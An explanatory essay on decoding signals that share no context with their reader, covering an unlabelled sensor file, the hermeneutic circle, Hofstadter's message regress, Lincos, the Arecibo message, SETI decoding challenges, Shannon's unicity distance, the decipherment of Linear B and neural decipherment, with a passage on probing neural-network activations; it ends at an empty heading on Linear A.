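# Decoding the communications of a mind with no shared context: the circle between meaning and context

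## What is the problem?

People who decipher lost scripts, break codes, study animal calls or examine the inner workings of AI systems all face a version of the circularity problem. To read an unfamiliar signal, they have to work out how it divides into parts and what those parts stand for. Each task often depends on the other, and both depend on context that the signal leaves out and that they must also recover.

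It doesn't take an exotic mind to produce it. Suppose a pressure sensor writes its readings to a computer file, and years later somebody finds the file with no name, no description and no sensor attached. The file is 1,209,600 bytes long. (A byte is eight binary digits, enough to write any whole number from 0 to 255.) Here are four ways to cut it up, all of which use every byte and leave nothing over:

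| What one record holds | Number of records | Running time at one record a second |
|---|---|---|
| A one-byte reading | 1,209,600 | 14 days |
| A one-byte reading from each of two sensors | 604,800 | 7 days |
| A four-byte reading | 302,400 | 3.5 days |
| A four-byte timestamp and a one-byte reading | 241,920 | 2.8 days |

The length alone doesn't favour any of these rows. In fact 216 different record lengths divide 1,209,600 evenly. If the finder knew that a single sensor ran for two weeks and took a reading every second, the first row would follow at once. But how long the sensor ran, and how often it took a reading, are among the things the finder hoped to learn from the file. (People who design messages for strangers can choose a more helpful length: the test message in *René Heller's SETI Decrypt Challenge* has 1,902,341 bits, which is 7 × 359 × 757 and leaves few ways to lay it out.)

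Even after dividing the file correctly, the finder still has to work out what each piece means. Say the finder settles on four-byte readings, and the first four bytes are 66, 200, 0 and 0. Computers have several conventions for combining four bytes into one number. Read as a whole number, these bytes make 1,120,403,456 in one order and 51,266 in the opposite order. In a common format for numbers with a decimal point, they make exactly 100. That last result looks the most sensible, but the finder still doesn't know the unit. A hundred kilopascals is roughly the air pressure at sea level, while a hundred pounds per square inch is the pressure in a hard bicycle tyre. The number may not even be a pressure. Many sensors record a raw count from the chip that measures their voltage, and converting that count into a pressure requires a reference voltage and a calibration table, neither of which is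 in the file.

Structure is how a signal divides into units and how those units combine and recur. In the file, this includes the length of a record and the order of its fields. Meaning is what the units stand for, such as the pressure at a particular second, or what they do for the system that uses them. Context is everything outside the signal that its user relies on, including the surroundings, the purpose, the conventions and the machinery that reads the signal. For the file, context includes the sensor's data sheet and the convention for combining four bytes.

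The finder can use patterns in the data to guess the record length. Timestamps climb steadily and neighbouring readings tend to be similar, so a good guess should make both patterns visible. This method is reasonable, but it already relies on guesses about meaning. Looking for smooth curves assumes that the file records a quantity that changes slowly, and looking for a rising field assumes that it includes a clock.

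People can know the structure of a file without knowing what it means, or know what it means without knowing its structure. Engineers who take apart undocumented file formats sometimes find that a certain byte must always be 203 but never learn why. Perhaps it is an internal version number. Anyone who plays a video game knows that the saved-game file restores the game from where they stopped, but hardly any player could say how its contents are laid out. In both cases, what people know came from outside the file. The engineers had software that rejected other values, and the player had pressed the save button.

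### The circle in text interpretation

Scholars of old texts met this difficulty long before computers. To understand a sentence in a book, a reader needs some idea of what the whole book is about, but the reader gets that idea by reading the sentences. Philosophers call this the hermeneutic circle, after hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. The idea that we understand the parts through the whole and the whole through its parts dates from antiquity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermeneutics* entry, and in 1808 the philologist Friedrich Ast declared it the "foundational law" of all understanding.

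Friedrich Schleiermacher, the German theologian and philosopher who lectured on interpretation between 1805 and 1833, made the circle much wider. He held that readers have to interpret a passage in light of the whole text, and the text in light of its language, period and genre, and the author's other works and psychology. Readers learn about those larger things, in turn, by reading passages. Schleiermacher did not think the circle was vicious. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Daniel Ernst Schleiermacher* entry reconstructs his reasoning, understanding comes in degrees, so readers can work through the parts as well as possible, form a rough view of the whole, use it to correct their reading of the parts, and repeat.

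In *What Kind of Problem is the Hermeneutic Circle?*, the philosopher C. Mantzavinos argues that the word "circle" misleadingly suggests a logical fault. A circular argument assumes its conclusion, and a circular definition uses the word it defines, but an interpreter does neither. Mantzavinos holds that psychology can study the movement between part and whole, because it begins when a reader fails to understand something automatically and has to form hypotheses about it. The philosopher Wolfgang Stegmüller, whom Mantzavinos discusses, found a closely related difficulty outside books, in astronomy, where researchers testing a hypothesis have to decide which parts of an observation count as fact and which come from background theory.

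Schleiermacher's procedure starts from a rough first reading of each part, which a reader of Plato who knows Greek can produce. He also required the interpreter to learn the historical context well before interpretation proper began. Someone who shares no context with the source, like the finder of the file, has neither the rough reading nor the background, so the argument that the circle is harmless doesn't apply to them without further work.

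### When mutual dependence has a solution

Unknowns that depend on each other can sometimes still be solved together. In the equations x + y = 5 and x − y = 1, each equation gives x only if y is known, and y only if x is known. Together they allow exactly one answer, x = 3 and y = 2. Solving for several mutually dependent unknowns at once is called a joint solution, and a decoder can hope to find one for structure, meaning and context.

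Going round the circle is one way to look for such a solution, but it can fail even when the solution exists. If the solver first guesses that y is 0, the first equation gives x = 5, and the second then gives y = 4. The first equation now gives x = 1, and the second gives y = 0 again, so the same values will repeat forever. Moving only halfway towards each new value of y works here. The solver goes from 0 to 2 instead of 4, gets x = 3, and stays there. So a decoder who is going in circles may need a better procedure rather than more evidence.

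It matters more whether the constraints leave only one solution. If the second equation is xy = 6 instead, then x = 3 and y = 2 is a solution, but so is x = 2 and y = 3. Swapping x and y leaves both equations unchanged, so they cannot determine which number is x. A third equation with the same symmetry, x² + y² = 13, holds for both solutions and so doesn't help choose between them. An equation that treats the two letters differently, such as x − y = 1, leaves only x = 3 and y = 2.

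A consistent exchange of this kind in what symbols stand for is a relabelling. If a relabelling leaves all the evidence unchanged, that evidence cannot rule it out. If the file really does hold alternating bytes from two identical sensors mounted side by side, swapping the labels "left" and "right" throughout changes none of the bytes. Another two weeks of readings would not show which sensor is which, but a wiring diagram would. Similarly, a decoder who judges possible layouts of a picture by how smoothly neighbouring dots shade into one another will score an image and its mirror image the same.

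The two sensors are a case of underdetermination, in which the available evidence fits more than one interpretation. There is a fact about which sensor is on the left, but the finder has no way to discover it. Indeterminacy is the stronger claim that no fact makes one of the interpretations right, so there would be nothing left to discover even with all possible evidence. An argument that establishes underdetermination doesn't by itself establish indeterminacy, though the two are easy to confuse.

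### What the decoder has access to

The number of facts a decoder can collect to choose between equally plausible interpretations depends mostly on what is available besides the signal. A lucky decoder may have parallel data, meaning the same content in a known and an unknown system, as on the Rosetta Stone. Without parallel data, someone decoding an inscription whose writers are long dead has only the signal and what they already believe about the world.

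In the summer of 2022, members of LessWrong, an online forum, tried a case of this kind. They had been arguing about *That Alien Message*, a story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which humanity works out the physics of another universe from a few frames of video. One member then posted a binary file under the title *Contest an alien message* and gave readers about two weeks to describe the process that had generated it. Commenters noticed that the bytes repeated in blocks of eight. One of them read each block in the standard eight-byte format for decimal numbers, and the values began 1.3, 2.1, −0.5. Others spotted that later numbers were halves, products and differences of earlier ones, and after two days a solver had a short program that reproduced the whole file exactly.

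That result is impressive, and it counts against the view that a bare file can never be decoded. But the solvers shared something important with the file's maker, the number format. In *Alien message contest solution* the organiser regretted using such a well-known encoding, and one participant in the original argument complained that it was trivial. The contest also produced a small example of relabelling. Many numbers came in pairs, a value followed by its negative, and one commenter observed that a plot of each pair against the number just before it looked about the same with the signs swapped. The information that fixed the order turned out to be much earlier in the file, in two numbers that gave the pair when each was subtracted from the other.

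Decoding is easier when the decoder can observe or question the sender. A linguist can watch what people do when they hear a word, and a programmer who has the game as well as the saved file can change one setting, save again and see which bytes change. The decoder can then choose some of the evidence to distinguish between two readings that have fitted equally well so far.

A decoder has the most to work with when the sender's machinery is open to inspection, as it is with AI systems. A neural network is a program that turns input into output through successive layers of arithmetic, using numbers called weights that are set by training. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who studies the insides of such networks, listed what researchers can do with this access, not all of which neuroscientists can do with a brain. They can record every artificial neuron's response to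 as many inputs as they like, without noise, and return later to the same neurons. They can read all the connections and their strengths. They can also intervene, which means changing part of a system and observing what changes downstream, by switching a neuron off or setting it to a chosen value.

Much of the work concerns activations. An activation is the list of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one piece of input, for example a word or part of a word. An embedding is also a list of numbers, but one that places a word or a whole text in a space where similar items lie close together, so that "dog" ends up nearer to "puppy" than to "invoice". To find out whether activations contain some particular piece of information, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that reads one labelled property from them. The simplest version is the linear probe, which *Building Production-Ready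 Probes For Gemini* (2026) credits to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio. For a text with activations x₁ to xₙ it computes

score = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · xₙ) / n

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in an activation, and the dot means "multiply the matching entries and add up the results". The researcher supplies examples with the answers attached, say sentences marked as French or not French, and training adjusts w until a high score goes with French.

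The labels are context that the researcher supplies. A probe can therefore test for a property that somebody has already thought of, but it can't list the properties that the network itself works with. Researchers have used probes to look for grammatical categories, semantic roles and sentence length, among other things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, urges care about what to conclude from the mere presence of information. A network may carry a fact in its activations without using it.

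So full access has not made these systems easy to read. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, pointed out that people often call artificial networks black boxes even though researchers can access every component. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the activations of the company's model Claude as encoding its thoughts, but says that researchers cannot easily decode them. Someone with a recorded activation knows much more than the finder of the sensor file, including the exact number format, the layer and the input that produced it. But they still don't know which of the numbers belong together, or what those numbers do for the network when they occur.

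## Can a message carry the instructions for reading itself?

A sender who expects the receiver to lack the context can try to include it in the message. Whoever set up the pressure sensor could have typed "one byte per reading, one reading per second" at the top of the file. A finder who reads English and knows how computers store letters would then have the answer, but any other finder would have 44 more bytes to decode.

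### Hofstadter's regress

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter built a general argument on this difficulty. He separates three layers in any message, which are easiest to see in a bottle washed up on a beach. The frame message shows that there is something to decode, in this case because the bottle is sealed and has a dry sheet of paper in it. The outer message shows how to decode it. For example, the finder may recognise Japanese from the look of the marks. The inner message is what the writer wanted to get across, perhaps a call for help or a haiku.

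The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. To get at the inner message, the finder needs a way of decoding it.
2. The writer can't hand over that method separately, because the bottle is all the finder has.
3. If the writer describes the method on the paper, the description becomes part of the inner message, and the finder must already be able to read the inner message to use it.
4. A second description, of how to read the first, runs into the same trouble, and so does a third.
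5. So no message can state its own decoding method to a reader who lacks it, and the reader has to supply something.

The writer could add "This message is in Japanese" in twenty other languages. That would help in practice, but an English speaker would still have to recognise the English sentence as English, and nothing written on the paper can do that for them. Hofstadter concludes that the outer message consists of triggers, features that set off the right idea in a suitable reader, and is never in an explicit language.

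The argument shows that the receiver must contribute something to a message's meaning, but not that the receiver supplies all of it, as what he calls the "jukebox" theory of meaning claims. Pressing A and 5 on a jukebox starts a song that was not in the buttons, and on this theory every message works the same way. But a gramophone record also needs a player, and the music still depends on the record. The same player produces different music from different records, and an engineer can match each stretch of groove to a stretch of sound.

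Hofstadter compares the regress to a dialogue by Lewis Carroll in which a Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles writes down a rule that the conclusion follows from them. The Tortoise accepts that rule too, but then wants another rule for applying the first, and they never reach the conclusion. If every inference required a further rule like this, nobody could infer anything, and by the same reasoning nobody could read anything. People do both, so something must stop the regress.

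### What stops it

Hofstadter answers that the chain of instructions ends with the brain, a physical object that runs without instructions. A baby can begin to learn a language without instructions in any language, because evolution has supplied machinery that picks out certain things as messages and starts to decode them.

That stops the regress, but taken alone it rather favours the jukebox theory, since what stops it is inside the receiver. So Hofstadter adds a claim about how similar receivers are. If "A-5" started the same song in every jukebox, and jukeboxes occurred in nature like galaxies or carbon atoms, people would reasonably call the song the meaning of "A-5". In the same way, he argues, meaning belongs to a message to the extent that the message "acts upon intelligence in a predictable way". He compares this with mass, which physicists treat as a property of the object itself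 because it stays the same from planet to planet, while weight changes.

This turns a puzzle about messages into a question about how far different intelligences respond alike. Hofstadter himself points out a flaw in the argument. If a meteorite punched through a gramophone record in space, most people would say that it missed the record's meaning because it isn't intelligent. But if "intelligent" just means "gets the same meaning out of symbols as we do", then all intelligences agree on meanings by definition, and the argument is what Hofstadter calls "circular, hence content-free". It needs a description of intelligence that doesn't depend on reading messages our way. Hofstadter had none in 1979, and hoped that psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers would come up with one within a few decades.

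He also tries the idea on two metal plaques adrift in space. The first has two dots, one above the other. The second has nine rows, with 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 dots. These are the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number from the third onwards is the sum of the two before it. A finder who already knew the rule and the purpose of the plaque could rebuild the whole sequence from the first plaque, but the two dots would be useless to anyone else. On the second plaque, a finder can check a guess at the rule against seven rows. Someone who has learned the rule this way can then apply it to new starting numbers, such as 1 and 3, which give 4, 7, 11, 18 and so on.

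A message can teach a reader how to read it by giving worked examples, but the examples depend on what the reader already does. If they are rows of dots, the reader has to count the dots, take them row by row, and expect a pattern to continue.

Examples can also fail because the sender has stripped out too much. Hofstadter thinks a civilisation that found a DNA molecule might work out from its chemistry what surroundings it needs, supply them, and get an organism out of it after perhaps millions of years of trying. If the same civilisation received only the sequence of bases, as abstract letters, he puts the odds at "virtually nil". The letters preserve the sequence but leave out the chemistry, which was the finder's only clue to the machinery that reads DNA.

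### Lincos

Hans Freudenthal, a mathematician at Utrecht, had by then written several hundred pages of worked examples for an audience in space. His book *Lincos* (1960), short for *lingua cosmica*, sets out a language for radio in which every new word appears among words the listener should already understand.

Even the first lesson is easy to get wrong. Freudenthal's *Towards a Cosmic Language* (1980), adapted from a 1958 article, gives an example. The sender transmits four dots, an unknown word POF, two dots, another unknown word RIK, and six dots. Then come two dots, POF, one dot, RIK, and three dots. The listener is meant to conclude that POF means "plus" and RIK means "equals". But POF could also mean "equals" and RIK "subtracted from", so that the first line reads "4 equals 2 subtracted from 6". Sending more sums would not help, because a = c − b whenever a + b = c, so both readings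 fit every example of this kind.

Freudenthal's remedy is to introduce one word of uncertain meaning at a time, beginning with lines such as four dots, RIK, four dots. These lines rule out "subtracted from" as the meaning of RIK. They don't quite establish that it means "equals", because "is no greater than" also fits every matching pair. The absence of four dots, RIK, five dots counts against "is no greater than", but only if the listener assumes that a helpful sender would have included that line.

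The later lessons are more ambitious. This selection follows Bruno Bassi's survey of the language, *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?* (1992), which replaces the radio signals with familiar symbols:

| What the sender transmits | What the listener should learn | What the listener must bring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 3 > 2 + 3, then 4 + 13 > 2 + 13, then 4 + a > 2 + a | *a* stands for any number | The expectation that a new sign in an old pattern generalises it |
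| *Dur*, a long dash, then "= *Sec* 3" | *Dur* is duration and *Sec* is a second | A way to time the dash |
| A noise, then a line that gives two clock times, the word *Fit* and the noise again | *Fit* means "happens" | The idea of reporting a past event |
| *Ha Inq Hb*, followed by a sum to solve | Ha and Hb are beings, and *Inq* means "says to" | Some experience of conversation |

The last row requires the listener to infer much more than the earlier ones. In one scene, Ha asks Hb to solve 4x = 10. Hb answers 10/4, and Ha replies *Mal*, "bad". Hb tries 1/4, which is also *Mal*, and then 5/2, which is *Ben*, "good". Since 10/4 is a correct answer, *Mal* can't mean "false". Ha wanted the fraction in its lowest terms, and a listener who doesn't know that convention has to infer it from these replies.

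The message is meant to start from nothing, but it relies on many such assumptions, some of which Freudenthal stated openly. He assumed that the listeners would be like humans in mental development, if not in body, and would recognise the stream of signals as a language. He also called pauses "self-explanatory" as punctuation. Bassi adds that the listeners would need intuitions about arithmetic similar to ours and a language that handles context and implication much as human languages do.

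The best-supported lessons are those in which the signal is an example of what it is about, such as four dots for the number four or a three-second dash for a duration of three seconds. Sender and receiver share the signal even if they share nothing else.

### The Arecibo message

On 16 November 1974, at a ceremony for the upgraded radio telescope at Arecibo in Puerto Rico, astronomers sent a picture towards the star cluster M13. It consists of 1,679 bits, the product of the prime numbers 23 and 73. A receiver who thinks of arranging the bits in a rectangle therefore has only two shapes to try, apart from a single line. The picture appears when the rectangle is 23 bits wide and 73 high, while the other arrangement looks like a jumble.

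The staff of the National Astronomy and Ionosphere Center, which ran the Arecibo telescope, listed the message's contents in *The Arecibo message of November, 1974* (1975). The picture starts with a counting scheme and uses it to identify hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus, then the components of DNA. Below these are a double helix, a human figure, the solar system and the telescope. The message gives the telescope's size in wavelengths of the radio signal, so a receiver can get the unit of length from the signal itself.

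The factorisation is quite a good outer message in Hofstadter's sense. It assumes that the receiver notices the total length, knows about primes, and thinks of arranging the bits in a flat rectangle. A receiver may not need the primes. Zenil, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction*, had a computer lay out the bits at many widths and estimate how complex each result was. The estimate dropped sharply at the correct width, because that width lines up the repeated shapes.

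But a receiver could recover the picture without understanding it. Zenil and colleagues also say that without human context, including some hint that the shapes are pictures at all, their meaning would be "essentially impossible to recognise". A receiver without eyes might work out the rectangle but not what the stick figure represents. Even a receiver with eyes might not understand a picture. The plaques on the two Pioneer spacecraft show a man with one arm lifted, and the astronomer Frank Drake asked whether a stranger would take this as a greeting or a threat, as Douglas Vakoch reported in *Universal Translator Might be Needed to Understand ET*.

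### Would other minds share our concepts?

How much a message like this can teach depends on what the receiver already has in mind. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that humans and aliens could converse if the aliens wanted to, because both would think in similar ways. By "intelligence" he meant the ability to solve hard problems, such as those involved in building spaceships. Hofstadter lacked a definition like this, which doesn't mention reading messages as humans do.

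One of Minsky's arguments is economic. Any problem-solver has limited time, space and materials, and he thought that ideas such as *object*, *cause* and *goal* are so useful for managing them that every intelligence would develop them. He called his other argument the sparseness principle. Two simple processes that produce similar results will tend to be identical, because there are too few simple processes for near-copies to exist.

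Minsky's evidence came from a small experiment with his student Daniel Bobrow. They went through the first few thousand Turing machines, idealised computers each defined by a short list of rules for reading and writing symbols. Most of the machines stopped, erased their input or got stuck in a loop. The few that did anything interesting all kept adding one symbol to a string, which amounts to counting. Any process that resembled counting without being the same would have to be much more complicated, so Minsky expected an evolving mind to find ordinary counting first.

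He also gives the everyday example of trying to invent an arithmetic without the number 4. If 2 + 2 is now 5, then 5 has to be even, and so do 7 and 9. Once everything is consistent again, the result is the old arithmetic with different names for the numbers.

This is a good reason to expect aliens to count, but it is weaker as a general theory of minds. Which machines turn out to be simple depends partly on the notation used to list them, and Minsky and Bobrow used only one. (Researchers now look for a similar convergence among separately trained AI models.) Minsky himself called his arguments "very weak", and expected sparseness to fail for complicated things, which can vary in many ways. He still thought it would support Lincos, including its short scenes of social life, although those scenes seem to be the kind of complicated thing he had warned about.

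David Dunér, a historian of ideas at Lund, objects in *Cognitive Foundations of Interstellar Communication* (2011) to messages designed to be independent of context, time and human nature. He argues that thinking develops through a body in a particular environment, and that even basic mathematics rests on the human habit of dividing the world into separate objects. Another creature might naturally start with continuous quantities instead. He considers Lincos "probably in vain".

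Dunér's more damaging point, which he takes from the semiotician Göran Sonesson, is that even aliens with exactly our mathematics would express it differently. The link between a symbol and what it stands for is a convention, and they would have no way of knowing it. Minsky's own example supports this. An arithmetic with the numbers renamed is the same arithmetic, so sharing it doesn't tell a receiver which name goes with which number.

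I don't think this counts equally against every part of a message. Four dots can show the number four with hardly any convention, while the word for "equals" needs more and *Mal* needs far more. Dunér accepts that extraterrestrials would probably have something like mathematics, so he and Minsky agree most about the first pages of Lincos and least about the scenes with Ha and Hb.

Dunér proposes starting with joint attention, in which two parties attend to the same thing and know that they are doing so. Humans might transmit the spectrum of the aliens' own star, and if the aliens answered with the spectrum of the Sun, each side would know that the other had understood. The aliens would still have to work out that a series of pulses represents a spectrum, so even this first message would need decoding. But the sender could use the reply to check whether the message had worked. If the star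 were fifty light years away, the reply would arrive at least a century after the message was sent.

### How human readers have done

People have tested such messages on each other since the early 1960s. In 1962 Drake sent an early version of the Arecibo message to the nine others who had attended a conference with him. According to *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017), only one of them answered. Bernard Oliver sent back a string of bits which, in the right layout, showed an olive in a martini glass. Oliver had clearly realized that the message was a picture, though his joke doesn't show that he understood its contents. About a year later, an electronics engineer decoded the message after seeing it in a magazine for amateur codebreakers.

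*Testing SETI Message Designs* (Busch and Reddick, 2009) describes the closest thing to a test of Lincos. Michael Busch, a planetary scientist, wrote a message of about 75 kilobits in a language of the same general type, without pictures, and Rachel Reddick, a physicist, tried to read it with little more than pencil and paper. She noticed that two strings were far more common than the rest and occurred almost equally often. The first often came directly before the second but never directly after it. She correctly concluded that the first was a closing bracket and the second an opening bracket. Once she had identified the brackets, she could pick out "equals" and "does not equal", then the numbers and arithmetic. Busch had included false pairings marked as unequal, evidence that is missing from Freudenthal's matching pairs.

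The hardest part for Reddick was the move from mathematics to physics, where the message introduced units through constants such as the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's. She finished in about twelve hours and correctly identified the Sun, the planets and the Earth's oxygen-rich atmosphere. She therefore recovered the meaning as well as the format, but she recognised the formula for water and already knew what the Sun is made of. Five undergraduates each spent up to an hour on the message and got less far. Three found the brackets, and two of those also found the signs for "equals" and "does not equal" and the notation for whole numbers.

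René Heller's 2016 challenge had many more participants. His message has seven pages, each 359 dots wide and 757 high. The first page marks out the frame, the second counts from 0 to 756, and the third lists prime numbers. The remaining pages have pictures, with a length and a time in binary above each one. Heller received 305 replies, including questions and insults, and 66 of them had the right answers. He estimates that about half of the 66 were solved independently. Most of the correct answers came after 7 May, by which time somebody had posted a spoiler online and Heller had revealed that the message was an image, how many pages it had, and the factors of its length.

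Most people who replied recognised the frame. They had help with the meaning of the numbers, though, because Heller had asked six questions in his announcement, beginning with the aliens' typical height and lifetime. The header above the picture of an alien gives 6.048 × 10³⁴ units of length. Heller's unit is 4.05 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, so this comes to 2.45 metres. The multiplication doesn't show that this is a height, or that it is typical. Solvers got that from the question, and Heller says it remains to be shown whether they would read the numbers correctly without such prompting. One participant found significance in the page width of 359, the largest prime below the 360 degrees of a circle, but this was a coincidence.

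Heller could mark the answers right or wrong, but nobody would be there to do that for a real message, which he accepts might have no single correct interpretation. *Beyond the Beacon* (2026), a paper on how states and companies might compete after a detection, warns that people could mistake a confident but wrong decoding for a genuine one.

In *A Sign in Space*, an art project by Daniela de Paulis, decoding a message was entirely separate from interpreting it. In May 2023 a European spacecraft orbiting Mars transmitted her team's message to Earth. A community of 5,000 volunteers extracted it from the raw radio data in ten days, according to ESA's *Alien signal decoded* (2024). Decoding it took until June 2024, when Ken Chaffin and his daughter Keli sent in a solution.

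The extracted message looked like scattered dots or a star map. According to the SETI Institute, the Chaffins treated it as the starting position of a cellular automaton, a grid whose dots move step by step under a fixed rule. If a two-by-two block of cells contains exactly one dot, the dot moves round the block by one cell. The message's header contained instructions for this. After 6,625 steps the dots form diagrams of five amino acids, which disappear at the next step.

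So this message did carry some of its own instructions, and two people managed to follow them, but they also used knowledge from outside it. Clusters of 1, 6, 7 and 8 dots stand for hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen, matching their atomic numbers. Ken Chaffin described this notation as "universal (hopefully)". Someone who had never seen a chemist's drawing of a molecule might have noticed that the dots had clumped together at step 6,625, but would have had less reason to stop there.

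The designers confirmed that amino acids were the intended content, KVIA reported, but the participants had not agreed on what the amino acids represented. That disagreement is weak evidence about messages in general, because de Paulis had set out to "foster multiple interpretations", as she told Green Bank Observatory. She said the Chaffins had found the ingredients of the recipe and it was now time to interpret it.

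## How much can be recovered from a signal alone?

In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon worked out how long a coded message has to be before a codebreaker can expect only one key to fit it, a length he called the unicity distance. It measures how much can be recovered from a signal alone, though the calculation assumes the codebreaker already knows quite a lot.

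In a simple substitution cipher, the sender swaps each letter of the alphabet for another and uses the same swaps throughout. There are 26! (26 × 25 × … × 1) possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so identifying one takes log₂(26!) ≈ 88.4 bits of information.

The codebreaker can reject a key if it turns the message into gibberish. How quickly this thins out the keys depends on how predictable the language is. If all sequences of letters were equally common, each letter would carry log₂(26) ≈ 4.7 bits. A letter of English carries only about 1.5, because readers can often guess what comes next. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of English. Each extra letter therefore cuts the number of wrong keys that still give plausible English by a factor of 2^3.2, or about nine. After n letters the expected number left is

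2^(88.4 − 3.2n)

which falls to one when n = 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters.

| Length of message | Wrong keys expected to give plausible English |
|---|---|
| 10 letters | 95,000 trillion |
| 20 letters | 22 million |
| 28 letters | 0.4 |
| 40 letters | About one in a trillion |

(Many of the surviving keys for a short message differ only in letters that don't occur in it, so they give the same reading.)

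The redundancy figure depends on outside knowledge. Shannon's codebreaker has statistics for English, knows that the message is in English, and knows what kind of cipher the sender used. Not knowing which language the message is in needn't matter much. Suppose the codebreaker has equally good statistics for 7,000 languages, roughly the number spoken today, and the message could be in any of them. That adds log₂(7,000) ≈ 12.8 bits of uncertainty, so they need four more letters. But if the message is in a language missing from the list, they have no redundancy figure to divide by, and they can't recognise the correct decryption when a key produces it.

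### How Ventris read Linear B

Linear B looked like a case of recovering meaning from a signal alone. The script appears on clay tablets from Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece, which the archaeologist Arthur Evans began digging up at Knossos in 1900. There was no bilingual text, and nobody knew what language the tablets were in. The architect Michael Ventris still deciphered the script in 1952, building on work by the classicist Alice Kober.

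Some of the structure was obvious. Small strokes separated the words, and pictures of animals and goods next to numbers showed that the tablets were accounts. The script had nearly ninety signs, too many for an alphabet and far too few for one sign per word, so each sign probably stood for a syllable. Even that inference relied on knowing how other scripts work.

Kober looked for words that began alike but ended differently. Here are three of the sets, with the sounds that Ventris later gave the signs:

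| Town | First form | Second form | Third form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knossos | ko-no-si-jo | ko-no-si-ja | ko-no-so |
| Amnisos | a-mi-ni-si-jo | a-mi-ni-si-ja | a-mi-ni-so |
| Phaistos | pa-i-ti-jo | pa-i-ti-ja | pa-i-to |

Kober did not know any of these sounds and could see only which signs were the same. In the third form of the first two rows, *so* replaces the sign now read as *si*. If the stem ended in a consonant and the grammatical ending supplied the vowel, as happens in many languages, these two signs must begin with the same consonant. By the same reasoning, *ti* and *to* share a consonant. Since *si* and *ti* come before the same endings, they probably share a vowel, and *so* and *to* probably do too.

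In 1948 Kober published a small grid of ten signs, with a row for each consonant and a column for each vowel. She died in 1950, and Ventris extended the grid to most of the common signs. This was a remarkable amount of structure to get from the tablets, but it didn't give the sound of any sign. The grid would have been the same if every *s* in the language had been a *t* and every *t* an *s*.

A grid does make guesses go further, because fixing one sign fixes the consonant of its whole row and the vowel of its whole column. Ventris's guesses went roughly like this:

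1. One sign often began words and seldom occurred inside them. Plain vowels behave like that in syllabic scripts, so he took it to be *a*.
2. Two other signs resembled *na* and *ti* in a later script from Cyprus that scholars could already read. The row of *na* crossed the column of *ti* at a third sign, which had to be *ni*.
3. This gave him a word reading *a-?-ni-?*. Amnisos was a harbour near Knossos that Homer mentions, so he tried *a-mi-ni-so*.
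4. With *so* in place, the grid turned another word into *?o-no-so*, which looked very much like Knossos.
5. More place names followed, and then ordinary words that resembled an old form of Greek, such as *ko-wo* for "boy" and *ko-wa* for "girl".

The outside knowledge came from a Cypriot script, Homer, a map of Crete and finally the Greek language. There are two good reasons to think Ventris didn't fool himself, though with so much help he easily could have. First, he had expected the language to be related to Etruscan, so he wasn't looking for Greek. Second, in 1953 Carl Blegen, excavating at Pylos on the mainland, tried the sound values on a tablet that had played no part in the decipherment. Next to a picture of a tripod cauldron he read *ti-ri-po-de*, and next to pictures of jars with three handles, four handles and none he found words meaning "three-eared", "four-eared" and "earless".

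### Decipherment by computer

Luo, Cao and Barzilay (2019), in *Neural Decipherment via Minimum-Cost Flow*, automated the later part of this job. Their program takes a list of words in a lost language and a list in a known related language, and has to pair up the cognates, which are words that descend from the same ancestor. Pairing the words requires knowing which signs correspond to which letters, but those correspondences have to be worked out from paired words.

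The program goes round this circle many times. It starts by treating all pairings as equally likely and trains a neural network to turn lost words into known ones. Then it uses the network to score every possible pair, chooses the best set of pairs overall, and trains a fresh network on the result. The program was apt to get stuck on a poor set of pairs, so at each round it moves only part of the way from the old set to the new one. For Linear B this was a tenth of the way. (The same trick rescued the solver of the simultaneous equations who kept going round in circles.)

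When every Linear B word had a Greek counterpart, the program matched 84.7% of them correctly. In a harder test, it had only 455 Greek names to work with, much like Ventris with his place names, and about half of the Linear B words had no counterpart. It got 67.3% right. For Ugaritic, an ancient relative of Hebrew, the figures were 93.5% and 65.9%.

These results depend heavily on the knowledge of languages that the researchers built into the program. For example, sounds in related words nearly always stay in the same order. When Luo and colleagues removed the part of the program that encouraged this, accuracy on the harder Ugaritic test fell from 65.9% to zero. The researchers also gave the program words that were already separated and had it use Greek, though Ventris had been surprised to find that Linear B recorded Greek. The Linear B words came from a modern list of deciphered words,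 with doubtful translations removed.

Many lost languages lack two of these aids, and Luo, Hartmann and colleagues (2020) tried to do without them in *Deciphering Undersegmented Ancient Scripts Using Phonetic Prior*. Their model takes text with few or no word breaks and searches for stretches that match words in a known language, working out the word divisions and the matches together. It also measures how close the two languages are, so it can be used to compare several candidate languages. To make up for the missing information, the researchers built in more phonetic information, such as the fact that a *k* is unlikely to turn into an *m*.

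The closeness measure picked out the right relatives for Gothic and Ugaritic. When the researchers applied it to Iberian, a language of ancient Spain that scholars can pronounce but mostly can't understand, they found no strong evidence of a link to Basque. This result agrees with the prevailing view and is probably correct, but it doesn't translate any Iberian. A program that works by matching a language to its relatives can do little for a language that has none, except show that the candidates don't fit.

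### Linear A and the Indus script in 2026

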